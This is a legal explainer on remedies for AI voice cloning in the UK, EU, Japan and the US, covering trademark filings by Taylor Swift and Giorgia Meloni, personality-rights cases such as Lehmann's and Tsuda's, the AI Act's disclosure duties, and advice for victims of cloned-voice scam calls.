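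This procedure has limits. The law doesn't cover purely personal activity, which may exclude some pranks, and it has exemptions for journalism and art. An anonymous uploader is also unlikely to answer an email. According to the UK Government, Equity said that the courts weren't properly enforcing performers' data rights, and the British Equity Collecting Society said that the ICO needed adequate resources.

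### A teacher's voice in an advertisement

Suppose a tutoring company in Manchester downloads a maths teacher's public lesson videos, clones her voice, and uses it to narrate an online advertisement. The company doesn't name her, but several parents recognize the voice. She works for a school and has never sold lessons.

| Claim | Main difficulty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off | She has no business, so she has no goodwill | Poor |
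| Performers' rights | The narration copies no performance, and an ordinary lesson may not count as one | Poor, though she could argue about the downloaded videos |
| Data protection | She has to show that the company used her recordings or that people can identify her | Good |
| Misuse of private information | The lessons were public and the advertisement reveals nothing private | Poor |
| Defamation | Recommending maths lessons rarely causes serious harm | Poor, unless parents think she broke her school's rules |
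| Contract | She has no agreement with the company | Very poor |

Data protection is her strongest claim. The company would probably say that it had a "legitimate interest" in using her recordings, which is one of the lawful reasons for using personal data under the UK GDPR. It would have to show that it needed her data and that her interests didn't outweigh its own. The first looks difficult because the company could have hired a narrator, and the second because a teacher who posts lessons for pupils doesn't expect her voice to be used to advertise someone else's lessons.

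She should save the advertisement and ask for a copy of all the data the company holds on her before she asks it to erase anything. This request is also free, and the reply may include the downloaded videos or the name of the cloning service. In the United States, she would usually have to sue first to get such evidence. She can also complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, which expects advertisers to hold proof that testimonials are genuine.

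If she goes to court, a claim for up to £10,000 may qualify for the small claims track, where the loser rarely has to pay the winner's legal fees. Awards for distress alone tend to be small, so getting the advertisement removed is probably worth more to her than the money.

Passing off would become a serious option if she also sold recorded lessons, because her customers might think she had endorsed a competitor.

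### The government's delayed consultation

In its March report, the government said that existing protections don't give most people meaningful control of their image or voice, and that it would consider whether "a new personality right may be appropriate". A House of Lords committee went further that month and recommended new laws against unauthorized digital replicas, according to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026). In a statement to Parliament, ministers promised a summer consultation.

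The summer passed without a consultation. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister Ian Murray to ask when it would start. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. According to Inquisitr, the culture department said at the end of November that the consultation would begin before the end of the year, but no launch had been announced by early December. A consultation only collects opinions, so any new right is probably still years away.

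### Equity's open letter

Equity is trying to speed this up. In a statement on 30 September, Equity (2026) argued that performers face a high risk of cloning because so many recordings of them are available, but that anyone can be a victim. In November it published an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, calling for "personality rights". The letter's signing page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, shows signatures rising from ten on 19 November to 5,000 on 25 November. Bryant (2026) reported in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* that the total had passed 6,000 by 30 November. Equity invited the public to sign too, so the total isn't a count of actors alone.

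The letter asks for rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness that any "performer, politician or member of the public" could use against malicious replicas. Its claim that there are "no protections in place" goes too far, because sharing fake intimate images without consent is already a crime and the teacher in Manchester has a decent data protection claim. The letter is right that no single law covers all the cases it describes.

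### Arguments for and against a new right

The main argument for a new right is that existing claims are poorly suited to the scale of the problem. Warner Music and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorized clones of their artists to streaming services, and that takedown notices had worked only some of the time. "Heart On My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd, had more than 9 million views and streams before it came down. Drake at least has the reputation needed to try suing for passing off, but a session singer might lose work to a clone and have no good claim.

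Film and television producers and technology companies mostly told the government that existing law was enough if properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned that even a narrow law could discourage storytelling and parody. Anthropic, the AI company, asked for rules that avoid "overbreadth". The British Copyright Council wanted a careful study of how any change would affect established bargaining between unions and producers. Mathilde Pavis, an academic and lawyer, suggested first gathering evidence on the market for replicas.

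Cloning also helps some people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease, by letting them communicate in an AI version of their old voice, according to The Jewish Chronicle. They consent to the copy, so a right based on consent shouldn't stop them, as long as the law also allows the copy to be made from old recordings when someone else owns the copyright.

Parliament could address the worry about parody by writing clear exceptions. The argument about enforcement is harder to judge. Industry representatives told the government that they made some use of data protection law but little use of other existing laws. People may not have tried hard enough, or their lawyers may have told them it wasn't worth trying. The government could learn more by examining complaints already made under existing laws, as some technology companies suggested. But its earlier consultation didn't ask about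 data protection or privacy, the areas most relevant to people who aren't famous.

### Property or dignity

Supporters of a new right disagree about what kind of right it should be. When the actor Hugh Bonneville joined the Save Our Voices Now campaign in August, he described his voice both as property and as part of who he is. Cooper-Fiske, in *Hugh Bonneville among stars backing campaign against AI voice cloning*, quotes him as saying "it's mine, it's part of my identity".

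Harbinja told TechRadar that dignity, personhood, identity and autonomy are a better basis for protecting a voice than ownership. A right based on these values would protect the teacher even if her voice had no market value, and she couldn't sign away all control of it in a bad contract.

The arguments for treating a voice as property are mostly practical. A performer who owns a right can license it, a studio knows what it is buying, and a court can measure the loss by the unpaid fee, as in Irvine's case. If the performer can transfer the right, a record company can also take on the cost of suing, but she risks having to transfer it to get work. Some performers told the government that they wanted control they could never sign over, while organizations that represent them commercially often wanted a transferable right.

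In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a different route in September, a bill to ban "digital twins" made without explicit consent. It would use the consent standard for special category data, so a cloning company couldn't avoid the ban by saying it never meant to identify anyone. But her draft definition also seems to cover the profiles that platforms build to target advertising, which would make the bill much broader than a law about replicas.

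Equity's plan combines the two approaches by giving professional performers a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, and giving everyone a right to object to unauthorized replicas. This seems the most sensible arrangement, as long as performers keep the right to object after licensing their voices. Performers can't transfer their existing moral rights in their performances, but they can waive them, so a studio can ask for a waiver in the contract. A new right to object would need to limit such waivers, or it would protect other people better than the actors who campaigned for it.

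## Claims over a cloned voice in the European Union and Japan

Several EU countries already have roughly the right that Equity wants for Britain. Their law treats a voice as part of a person's personality, so people can object to a clone of their voice even if they aren't famous and have nothing to sell. In September 2026, a Tokyo judge became the first in Japan to say that the law protects voices. Swift could also rely on European personality rights, but in October her company applied for a trademark in the EU, as it had in the United States.

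### The Swift and Meloni applications

On 6 October 2026, Swift applied to register her spoken "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" as a trademark for services in Class 41, which Metro Puerto Rico summarizes as almost every way of supplying music and entertainment, including shows, online services, news and interviews. A registration would cover all 27 EU countries.

Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had filed a similar application the day before, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Taylor Swift pide proteger en el mercado europeo su voz* (2026). Her four-second recording contains the words "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" ("I am Giorgia Meloni"), which echo a 2019 speech that became a viral dance remix. Zampano presents the filing as a defense against deepfakes, although the one official who confirmed it did so anonymously. EFE says only that this was possibly her aim.

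Zampano doesn't list the goods or services Meloni claimed. Books would be an obvious choice, since her 2021 autobiography is titled *Io sono Giorgia*. Her work as prime minister wouldn't count, because governing isn't a trade.

A filing deadline probably explains the timing of Swift's European application better than the idea that she copied Meloni. Under an international treaty, an applicant who files abroad within six months of a first application can keep the earlier date. Swift's company filed in the US on 24 April and applied in Europe 18 days before the 24 October deadline. If it claimed the earlier date, its application would rank ahead of any similar application filed in Europe over the summer.

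Neither mark could have been registered by early December. The EUIPO publishes each application it accepts and then gives others three months to oppose it. Even if the office had published Swift's application on the day it arrived, that period would run until 6 January 2027.

### Filing without having sold anything

The biggest difference from the US is that the EUIPO doesn't ask for a specimen. An applicant uploads a sound file, lists the goods or services, and pays €850 for one class, €50 for a second and €150 for each one after that. She doesn't have to show that she has used the sound in business or declare that she intends to, so the schoolteacher who couldn't complete the American form could apply in the EU.

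She would still have to show that the sound was distinctive. In 2021 the EU's General Court agreed with the EUIPO that the sound of a drinks can opening, followed by a short silence and a fizz, was not a trademark, because buyers would hear it as part of opening a drink. In 2025 the same court overturned the office's refusal to register a two-second jingle for Berlin's public transport company. Whether a recording of speech qualifies usually depends on the words. A clearly spoken name that would qualify as a written trademark will normally qualify as a sound too, so Swift and Meloni both have good prospects. As in the US, registration would be little evidence that the voice itself is distinctive.

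The EUIPO also doesn't refuse an application because it resembles somebody else's mark. The owner of the earlier mark has to notice and oppose the application. The American examiner blocked *The Life of a Showgirl* over "Confessions of a Showgirl", but a European examiner would not have done so.

Once an EU trademark has been registered for five years, anyone can ask the EUIPO to revoke it if the owner hasn't genuinely used it in the EU during a continuous five-year period. A defendant in an infringement case can also demand proof of use. But nobody checks for use automatically, and the owner can renew after ten years without sending any evidence, so an unused registration can survive for a long time if no one challenges it.

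This makes it easier to register a phrase purely as a defense, but such a registration can be challenged. In *Sky v SkyKick* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a registration can be invalid for bad faith if the applicant never meant to use the mark and wanted an exclusive right for purposes outside the normal functions of a trademark. An opponent could argue that stopping deepfakes is such a purpose. Swift has a good answer, because she used the greeting in two album advertisements before her company filed anything. Meloni's answer depends on what she plans to sell. The teacher would have the weakest answer of the three, because she only wants to stop people from copying her voice.

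The bad faith rule also protects people against trademarks registered by strangers. In 2019 the General Court upheld the cancellation of a "Neymar" trademark that a Portuguese businessman had registered before the Brazilian footballer moved to Europe. Someone who registered a clone of a celebrity's greeting would probably lose the trademark in the same way. A private person would find it harder to prove that the applicant had her in mind, but if the clip contained her name, she could also rely on her right to that name under national law.

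### What an EU registration could stop

An EU trademark is strongest against an identical sign used for identical services, because the owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was confused. The Court of Justice treats a sign as identical if the average consumer wouldn't notice the differences. A good clone of "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" at the start of a fake music channel might meet this test.

If the sign or the services are only similar, the owner has to show a likelihood of confusion, much as in the US. Swift would struggle to show this against a cookware advertisement, since pans are nothing like entertainment. She could instead use a separate rule for marks with a reputation, which covers unrelated products if the advertiser takes unfair advantage of the mark or harms it. This rule is easier to use than American dilution law because the mark doesn't have to be famous everywhere. In a 2009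 case about a fruit juice, the Court of Justice held that a reputation throughout Austria could be enough. But the greeting itself would need the reputation, as with dilution.

If the clone said something else, the registration would probably be no more useful in the European Union than in the United States. Zampano cites Italian media reports that even a successful application wouldn't automatically prevent AI imitations of Meloni's voice and would only give her an additional legal tool.

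A sound mark is poorly suited to Meloni's problems. Zampano describes a fake picture of her in her underwear and fake pornographic images that led to a case still pending in an Italian court, and a sound mark covers neither. An invented speech posted by a political opponent would contain her voice, but trademark law applies only to use in the course of trade. She could act against an investment scam that opened with her phrase if she registered the phrase for financial services or showed that it had a reputation.

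After fake images of Meloni appeared in May, she said, "I can defend myself, but many others cannot." A personality right would help most of those people more than a trademark would.

### Personality rights in four countries

The EU has no single personality right, so each country's law determines who can object to a clone and what remedies they can get. None of the rules in this table requires the person to be famous.

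| Country | Main rule for a cloned voice | Useful details |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A general personality right, developed by the courts | A court can order removal even if the publisher wasn't at fault |
| Spain | A 1982 law on honor, privacy and image, which names the voice | It covers advertising and commercial use, presumes harm, and gives four years to sue |
| France | A crime of publishing AI-made speech of a real person without consent | The maximum online penalty is two years in prison and a €45,000 fine |
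| Italy | A crime of spreading deceptive AI-altered voices that cause unjust harm | The penalty is one to five years in prison, and the victim normally has to file a complaint |

The Spanish law probably fits the teacher's case best if a tutoring company uses her cloned voice in an advertisement. It was written for printed advertisements and radio, but it makes using a person's voice for advertising an unlawful intrusion. It also presumes harm, so she doesn't have to show what she lost.

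The French offense, by contrast, doesn't apply if the clip is clearly labelled as made by AI or if that is obvious. A labelled clone of the teacher's voice might not be a crime in France. She could still bring a civil claim, because French courts have treated the voice as an attribute of personality since the 1970s.

Italy's offense dates from October 2025, under Meloni's government. It covers a deceptive voice clone regardless of the words spoken, which a trademark registration of four words can't do.

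A victim can use these laws without going to court first. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must let anyone report illegal content, and must then decide on the report and tell the person the result. If the victim writes that "this video uses my voice in an advertisement without consent, contrary to Spain's Organic Law 1/1982", the moderator has a legal reason to act, even where a complaint under the platform's own rules might fail. If the platform refuses, she can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body for little or no charge, although the platform doesn't have to follow that body's decision.

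### Bruce Willis's German voice

The clearest European decision on an AI voice clone came in August 2025, when one of Berlin's regional courts ruled for Manfred Lehmann. German audiences know his voice well because he has dubbed Bruce Willis for decades. A YouTuber had used an AI-generated imitation of it to narrate two political videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Commenters recognized the voice.

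The court held that the general personality right covers a person's voice, whether a human or a computer imitates it. A Hamburg court had ruled similarly in 1989 on radio commercials that imitated the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. Under German law, unlike the California statute that didn't help Bette Midler, who or what made the sound hardly matters if listeners recognize the person.

The YouTuber argued that his videos were satire. The court accepted that he was free to criticize politicians, but he could have done so in any voice. The videos used Lehmann's voice to draw an audience, not to comment on him, and listeners might have thought he supported the videos' message or the shop.

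The court ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000 plus legal costs from before the lawsuit. It estimated that Lehmann could reasonably have charged €2,000 for each video. The claim rested on unjust enrichment, meaning that the YouTuber had received something valuable without paying for it, so Lehmann didn't have to prove that the YouTuber knew he was breaking the law.

The sum is far smaller than Tom Waits's award, mainly because German courts don't award punitive damages. It also depends on Lehmann selling his voice for a living, since a teacher couldn't easily put a price on narrating two videos. She could still get a court order to stop the use of her voice, which is what most people want, but German courts award money for hurt feelings only when the violation is serious. A pornographic clone would probably qualify, unlike a mildly embarrassing advertisement for maths lessons.

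The decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges. It is still a better guide for European performers than the American cases on singers, because it involves AI and Lehmann's voice is much more familiar than his name. Many German courts expect an application for an urgent order within a month or two of discovering the copying.

### Data protection across borders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the teacher largely the same rights as the British version to object, to have data erased and to be compensated, so the request suggested for a British company would also work in Munich.

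Messo (2026) concludes that courts can read the European human right to private life as protecting a voice, both as personal data and as an aspect of personality. In *The Unauthorised Commercial Use of Person's Voice in AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Messo considers the current protection insufficient and suggests a specific right of publicity. But the thesis concentrates on copyright treaties and human rights law, and a claimant would normally start with national law and the GDPR.

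The GDPR can apply to a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there. The teacher can complain free of charge to the data protection authority in her own country. If the company is based in another EU country, the authorities have to work together, which can take years. She can also sue in the courts of the country where she lives, without waiting for the authorities to finish.

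Anyone can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but the Court of Justice held in 2023 that they have to prove the breach harmed them. It also held that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Courts can compensate distress, but they can't award extra money to punish the company.

A claim over misuse of personal data may win only an apology, as a Latvian case shows. The country's consumer protection agency made an online video about the risks of buying used cars, with a character who imitated a well-known motoring journalist. He hadn't consented, and the agency refused his request to take the video down. A Latvian appeals court found that the agency had used his personal data unlawfully and ordered it to apologize, but awarded no money. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an apology can be enough compensation if it fully makes up for the harm.

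The imitator in that video was human, but the case could still help victims of voice clones because the Latvian courts treated a performance that only resembled the journalist as a use of his personal data. An advertiser who denies using a person's recordings may therefore still be liable under the GDPR, provided that people can tell whom the voice imitates.

German courts have also kept awards low. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that people whose details had leaked from Facebook could claim compensation for losing control of their data, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so the right to erasure is more valuable than the right to compensation.

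### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people to disclose many voice clones, but it doesn't ban them. It puts separate duties on the company that provides the AI tool and on the person or business that uses it.

The provider has to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. Ordinary editing tools that don't substantially change a recording are exempt.

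The user has to tell the audience that a "deep fake" is artificial no later than when they first hear it. The Act defines a deep fake as images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of the teacher's voice advertising a betting app fits this definition, since she is an existing person even if few listeners know her. In clearly artistic, satirical or fictional works, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional activity, so a fan who clones Swift's voice for fun at home doesn't have to label the result.

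The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May to give providers whose systems were already on the market by 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. A clip made in the autumn with an older tool may therefore contain no mark, and a missing mark doesn't prove that the speech is real.

A label doesn't give the teacher a right to have the clip removed. The betting company could comply fully with Article 50 by announcing at the start of its advertisement that the voice is AI-generated, and the advertisement would still use her voice to recommend gambling. But according to the Act's preamble, complying with these duties doesn't make the content lawful under other rules, so she could still rely on her personality right or the GDPR.

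If the company leaves the label out, she can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The authority can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but she would receive none of the money. The machine-readable mark may be more useful to her than the label, because it could help convince a moderator that a clip is synthetic, and she would then only have to show that the voice is hers.

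### Denmark's proposed law

In 2025 the Danish government published a draft amendment to the Copyright Act aimed specifically at realistic AI copies. It would ban publishing a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance, voice or other personal characteristics without their consent. The protection would cover everyone, not just performers, and last until 50 years after the person's death. A companion rule would protect artists against digital imitations of their performances.

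The Danish draft allows parody, satire and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. It would let the person imitated demand removal, and compensation under the ordinary Danish rules. The draft sets no minimum award like the $5,000 in the NO FAKES Act, so a victim with no financial loss might get the clip removed but receive very little money.

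The Danish government had planned for a new right over people's faces and voices to start on 31 March 2026, but Denmark held a general election that spring, and unfinished bills lapse when an election is called. News reports in 2025 often described Danes as already owning the copyright in their faces and voices. Anyone hoping to use the new right can check the parliament's website for an act that has passed and for its starting date. Until then, a Danish teacher can rely on the GDPR and on general Danish law about the misuse of a person's identity.

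Putting the right in the Copyright Act could have a practical benefit, because platforms already have staff and forms for copyright complaints.

### Kenjiro Tsuda and the TikTok narrator

The Japanese case began with a TikTok account that used a deep male voice to tell stories about urban legends and the paranormal. Many viewers thought the narrator sounded like Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor with a well-known baritone who plays Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the account was called "Nanami".

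Tsuda sued TikTok's operator in the Tokyo District Court in November 2025, and the complaint listed at least 188 videos. Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* described the case as probably the first in Japan over an AI copy of a celebrity's voice. The videos appeared between July 2024 and September 2025 and earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month, according to *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다* (박, 2026). If the account earned that much in each of those 15 months, it made 7.5 million to 11.25 million yen in total.

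Tsuda relied on the right of publicity, which in Japan comes from court decisions, and on the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Under the Act, he argued that viewers would mistake the AI voice for his. TikTok replied that the narration used a "generic male voice", and that the uploader had said on another website that he trained the AI on a friend's voice (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*).

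By May 2026 the account was gone, and TikTok said it no longer had the videos on its servers. On 30 September the court dismissed Tsuda's claim because there was nothing left to delete.

The judges still considered whether the law protects a voice. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi said that a voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". Using Tsuda's voice without permission, clearly to exploit its commercial appeal, could properly be considered an infringement of publicity rights. KAI-YOU, a Japanese pop culture site, reports that the right covers a voice only if it has the power to attract customers.

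### How much the ruling settles

The court granted legal protection to voices, as Yamaguchi's headline says, but Tsuda lost, as Amber V's says. The court did not order the deletion he asked for, and he received no money because he had not asked for any. But Japanese voice actors can now cite a judge who accepted their main argument.

Other courts don't have to follow that judge, because the decision comes from a trial court and the remarks about publicity rights weren't strictly needed to dismiss a claim over deleted videos. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December. Tsuda would normally have had two weeks to appeal after receiving the judgment, and he would have had to explain why he still needed an order. TikTok won, so it ordinarily couldn't appeal just because it disliked the reasoning.

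The ruling is more persuasive because it is consistent with the government's advice. In August, Japan's Justice Ministry published an expert panel's report on the unauthorized use of voices and likenesses. The ministry wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use the report as a guideline, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*. The panel describes a voice as a symbol of personality and places it under the right of publicity. Jiji Press' *Japan Panel Backs Liability for Unauthorized AI Use of Voices* (2026) reports that if a court finds an infringement, the person affected can demand compensation or the removal of posts. 박 adds that companies that develop or provide AI tools may share liability in some cases.

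In Japan, a use violates the publicity right only if it is aimed solely at exploiting a celebrity's power to attract customers. The Supreme Court set out this test in the leading case, a 2012 decision against the pop duo Pink Lady. They had sued a magazine for printing 14 old photographs of them without permission in an article about dieting to their dance routines. The court gave three examples of uses that violate the right: selling the likeness as something to enjoy in itself, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising. A documentary that briefly recreates an actor's voice to explain his career might fall outside all three.

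Tsuda's narrator seems closer to the first example, since many people presumably watched for the voice. If the uploader really had trained the AI on a friend who sounds similar, the case would have been harder, because a court would have had to decide whether he chose that voice to exploit Tsuda's appeal. The account's name would have been evidence that he did.

Supporters of a new law can point to the scale of the copying. 박 cites a survey by a Japanese nonprofit that protects publicity rights, which found more than 40,000 posts using voices without permission. The posts had 335 million views, and the estimated losses were 3 billion to 4.5 billion yen. The number of posts is more informative than the loss estimate, which works out at about 9 to 13 yen per view. That looks high for short online videos, and the organization has an interest in a large figure.

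Japan's government has so far preferred to clarify existing law. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan bets old personality rights can handle the AI clone era*, argues that this leaves difficult questions of control and liability unresolved. The official summary in the Justice Ministry (法務省) report *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会 取りまとめ報告書* (2026) quotes a government plan to keep discussing whether new legislation is needed, including changes to the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

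### People in Japan who aren't famous

The publicity right doesn't help a teacher in Japan, because her voice doesn't attract customers. She would need to rely on her interest in her personality and dignity. The Japanese actors' union 日俳連 mentions this as a separate basis for protection in *法務省検討会の「肖像・声の無断利用」報告書案 声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026), a plain-language guide to a Justice Ministry panel's draft report. According to the guide, a clone can infringe a person's rights even if it doesn't match any recording, as long as the voice, the way of speaking and details such as a name or picture together identify the person.

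The union also warns its members that using a voice without permission isn't always unlawful. Courts consider the purpose, the context, whether anyone profits and how serious the harm is. For pictures of people, the Supreme Court asks whether the use goes beyond what a person should have to tolerate in society, and a judge would probably apply much the same test to a voice. A fake sexual recording of the teacher would almost certainly go beyond that limit, but a harmless joke among colleagues might not.

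Her position is less certain than Tsuda's because the Justice Ministry's panel concentrated on performers. One of the ministry's working papers, *想定事例に関する検討資料⑵*, covers ordinary people in a supplementary note to its discussion of portrait rights. The Tokyo ruling helps her a little because the judge called the voice a symbol of personality, which is a reason to protect it that doesn't depend on fame.

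She should start with the platform. Since April 2025, Japanese law has required the largest platforms, including TikTok, YouTube's owner Google, Meta and X, to take removal requests from people whose rights a post has infringed and normally to answer within seven days, though they don't have to remove the post. If she wants compensation, she can ask a court to order the platform to identify the uploader, but she should ask quickly because connection records may last only a few months.

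Tsuda's case also shows the risk of seeking only deletion. The account closed while he was suing, which ended the copying but left him with nothing to win. A claim for compensation against the uploader would have remained after the account closed.

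## When a cloned voice is used in a scam call

Victims of a scam call have far fewer ways to respond than victims of an online video. If a stranger phones the maths teacher's father in her cloned voice and asks for money, there is no post to report, no account to trace and usually no recording. The caller may be abroad and using a false number. Even if Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, it probably wouldn't cover a private call.

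The call also wrongs two people in different ways. The father loses money. The teacher loses control of her voice, but she may have no financial loss to claim and may hear about the call only after it is over. Most of the relevant law is designed to help people in the father's position.

### What the loss figures count

No official body publishes a separate total for voice-cloning scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, has the closest figures. The center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, but investment scams made up about 71% of the money lost in them. "Distress" scams, in which somebody poses as a relative in trouble, made up a tiny share.

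The FTC counts imposter scams of every kind, and Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* (2026) notes that they arrive by text, email and social media as well as by phone. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, publishes losses by type of scam in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The report's impersonation categories cover fake police officers, bank staff and organizations, but not fake relatives.

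| Source | What it counts | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| FBI | Distress scams | Over $5 million |
| FTC | All imposter scams | $3.5 billion |
| UK Finance | Fake police or bank staff | £55.5 million |
| UK Finance | Other fake organizations | £36.9 million |

The FBI's distress figure is probably too low. Many victims never file a complaint, and each complaint gets only one crime type, so a fake kidnapping may count as extortion instead. The AI total depends on victims mentioning AI, but some don't realize they heard a clone, and others may mistake a human impersonator for AI.

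Estimates of unreported losses vary widely. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, estimates that online scams actually cost 7 to 25 times the $21 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025. A Gallup survey described by Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, suggests losses of $68 billion, about three times the reported amount. It also found that 12% of the scams people described involved AI or a deepfake. The survey can include scams that victims never reported to the authorities, but it can miss AI that they didn't notice.

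The British figures show no sign of a surge. Losses in both impersonation categories fell in 2025 to their lowest since comparable records began in 2020.

### The call to Deborah Del Mastro

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, got a call from a local number. She describes the call in Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). A man asked whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks and claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had taken her. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter, Sarah, panicking and apologizing, until the sound cut off.

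The man told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and ordered her to get dressed and leave the house. For about five and a half hours he sent the couple from place to place. She sent $5,400 to Mexico through MoneyGram and Western Union, according to Knutsson (2026), who interviewed her. He said she would find Sarah at a grocery store. When Sarah wasn't there, Del Mastro phoned her and learned she had been at work the whole time.

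Arshad reports that the police are investigating and that Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back. In July she was a witness at a Senate hearing listed in the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

The published accounts don't prove that the voice was a clone. An early report, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026), called the use of AI "suspected", but later headlines stated it as fact. Del Mastro recognized a distressed voice over the phone around the time the caller asked her about panic attacks. Fake kidnapping calls are older than voice cloning, and a sobbing actor can also fool a frightened parent.

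Jennifer DeStefano received a similar call in Arizona in 2023, but Courthouse News reports that she heard from her husband, who was safe with their daughter, before she could send any money. Both mothers discovered the fake when they reached the daughter or someone with her, not by listening to the voice.

### What to do during and after the call

The father should hang up and phone his daughter on the number he already has. If she doesn't answer, he can try her school or a friend. If he is afraid to hang up, somebody else can make the call while he keeps the scammer talking. He should call the police straight away if he still thinks she is in danger.

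The evidence for this step is good, although it comes from cases and listening experiments, not trials of the advice. People often mistake cloned voices for real ones, so listening more carefully isn't a reliable test. Seeing familiar faces on a video call isn't reliable either. In 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected a scam, but fake colleagues on a video call persuaded him to pay about $25.6 million. A separate call to the real finance chief could have exposed the fraud.

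If the father stays on the line, he should ask for a code word agreed in advance or a question that only his daughter could answer. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommended a code word to Arshad, and the FBI has given similar advice since 2024. *AI voice cloning is everywhere*, a Tom's Guide article about Swift's filings, makes the same suggestion but wrongly says that everyone's voice is now federally protected.

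Experts sensibly advise using a code word, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Hyun's research finds that people lower their defenses when a voice resembles one they know, which is why families need another check. It doesn't show whether a panicking parent will remember to use one. The code word shouldn't be something a stranger could find online, such as a pet's name. If the caller plays a few words and cuts the voice off, as in Del Mastro's case, the parent should treat the test as failed.

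If the father has already paid, he should contact his bank or the transfer company at once and ask it to stop or recall the payment. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took up. This supports acting quickly, but it doesn't predict his chances well, because the average case involved almost $300,000 and many were frauds against businesses. A few thousand dollars collected in cash is much harder to recover.

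The remaining steps come mainly from official advice. The IC3 tells people to keep original records, payment details and the criminals' phone numbers. For the father, that means keeping the call log, any voicemail, and receipts with their reference numbers. He should then report the scam to the local police, the FBI and the FTC. The national reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland is Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud. People in Scotland report to Police Scotland.

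Reporting a scam can help investigators even if the victim doesn't get the money back. The FBI used complaints to identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims of one network that targeted older people, and this led to arrests in November 2025.

The teacher should warn her other relatives and her friends, because a scammer with a working clone can phone someone else. She can also give the police a statement that she never made the call.

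### What the law gives each person

The caller commits fraud in both the United States and Britain, whether the voice comes from AI or an actor. But callers are hard to find, and even if the police find the caller, the law offers very different help to the person who was deceived and the person whose voice was cloned.

| Law | The person deceived | The person copied |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and extortion law | Possible court-ordered repayment after a conviction | Usually no money |
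| FCC ruling on AI voices | A claim for $500 to $1,500 per unlawful call | Nothing, unless they received a call |
| FTC impersonation rule | Possibly a share of money the FTC recovers | Nothing directly |
| US bank refund rules | Usually nothing if they made the payment themselves | Nothing, unless it was their account |
| UK bank refund rules | Usually a refund for a transfer between UK accounts | Nothing, unless it was their account |

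The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act generally bans calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The father could argue that this ban covers a single call in which a scammer plays a cloned clip, because it applies even when the caller doesn't use an automatic dialer. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation, but "artificial" is a natural description of a clone.

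The ruling came a few weeks after robocalls using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, and a phone company agreed to pay $1 million. Neither penalty compensated Biden for the use of his voice. The FCC is more effective against mass calls like these, which leave records with phone companies, than against a single call to a family.

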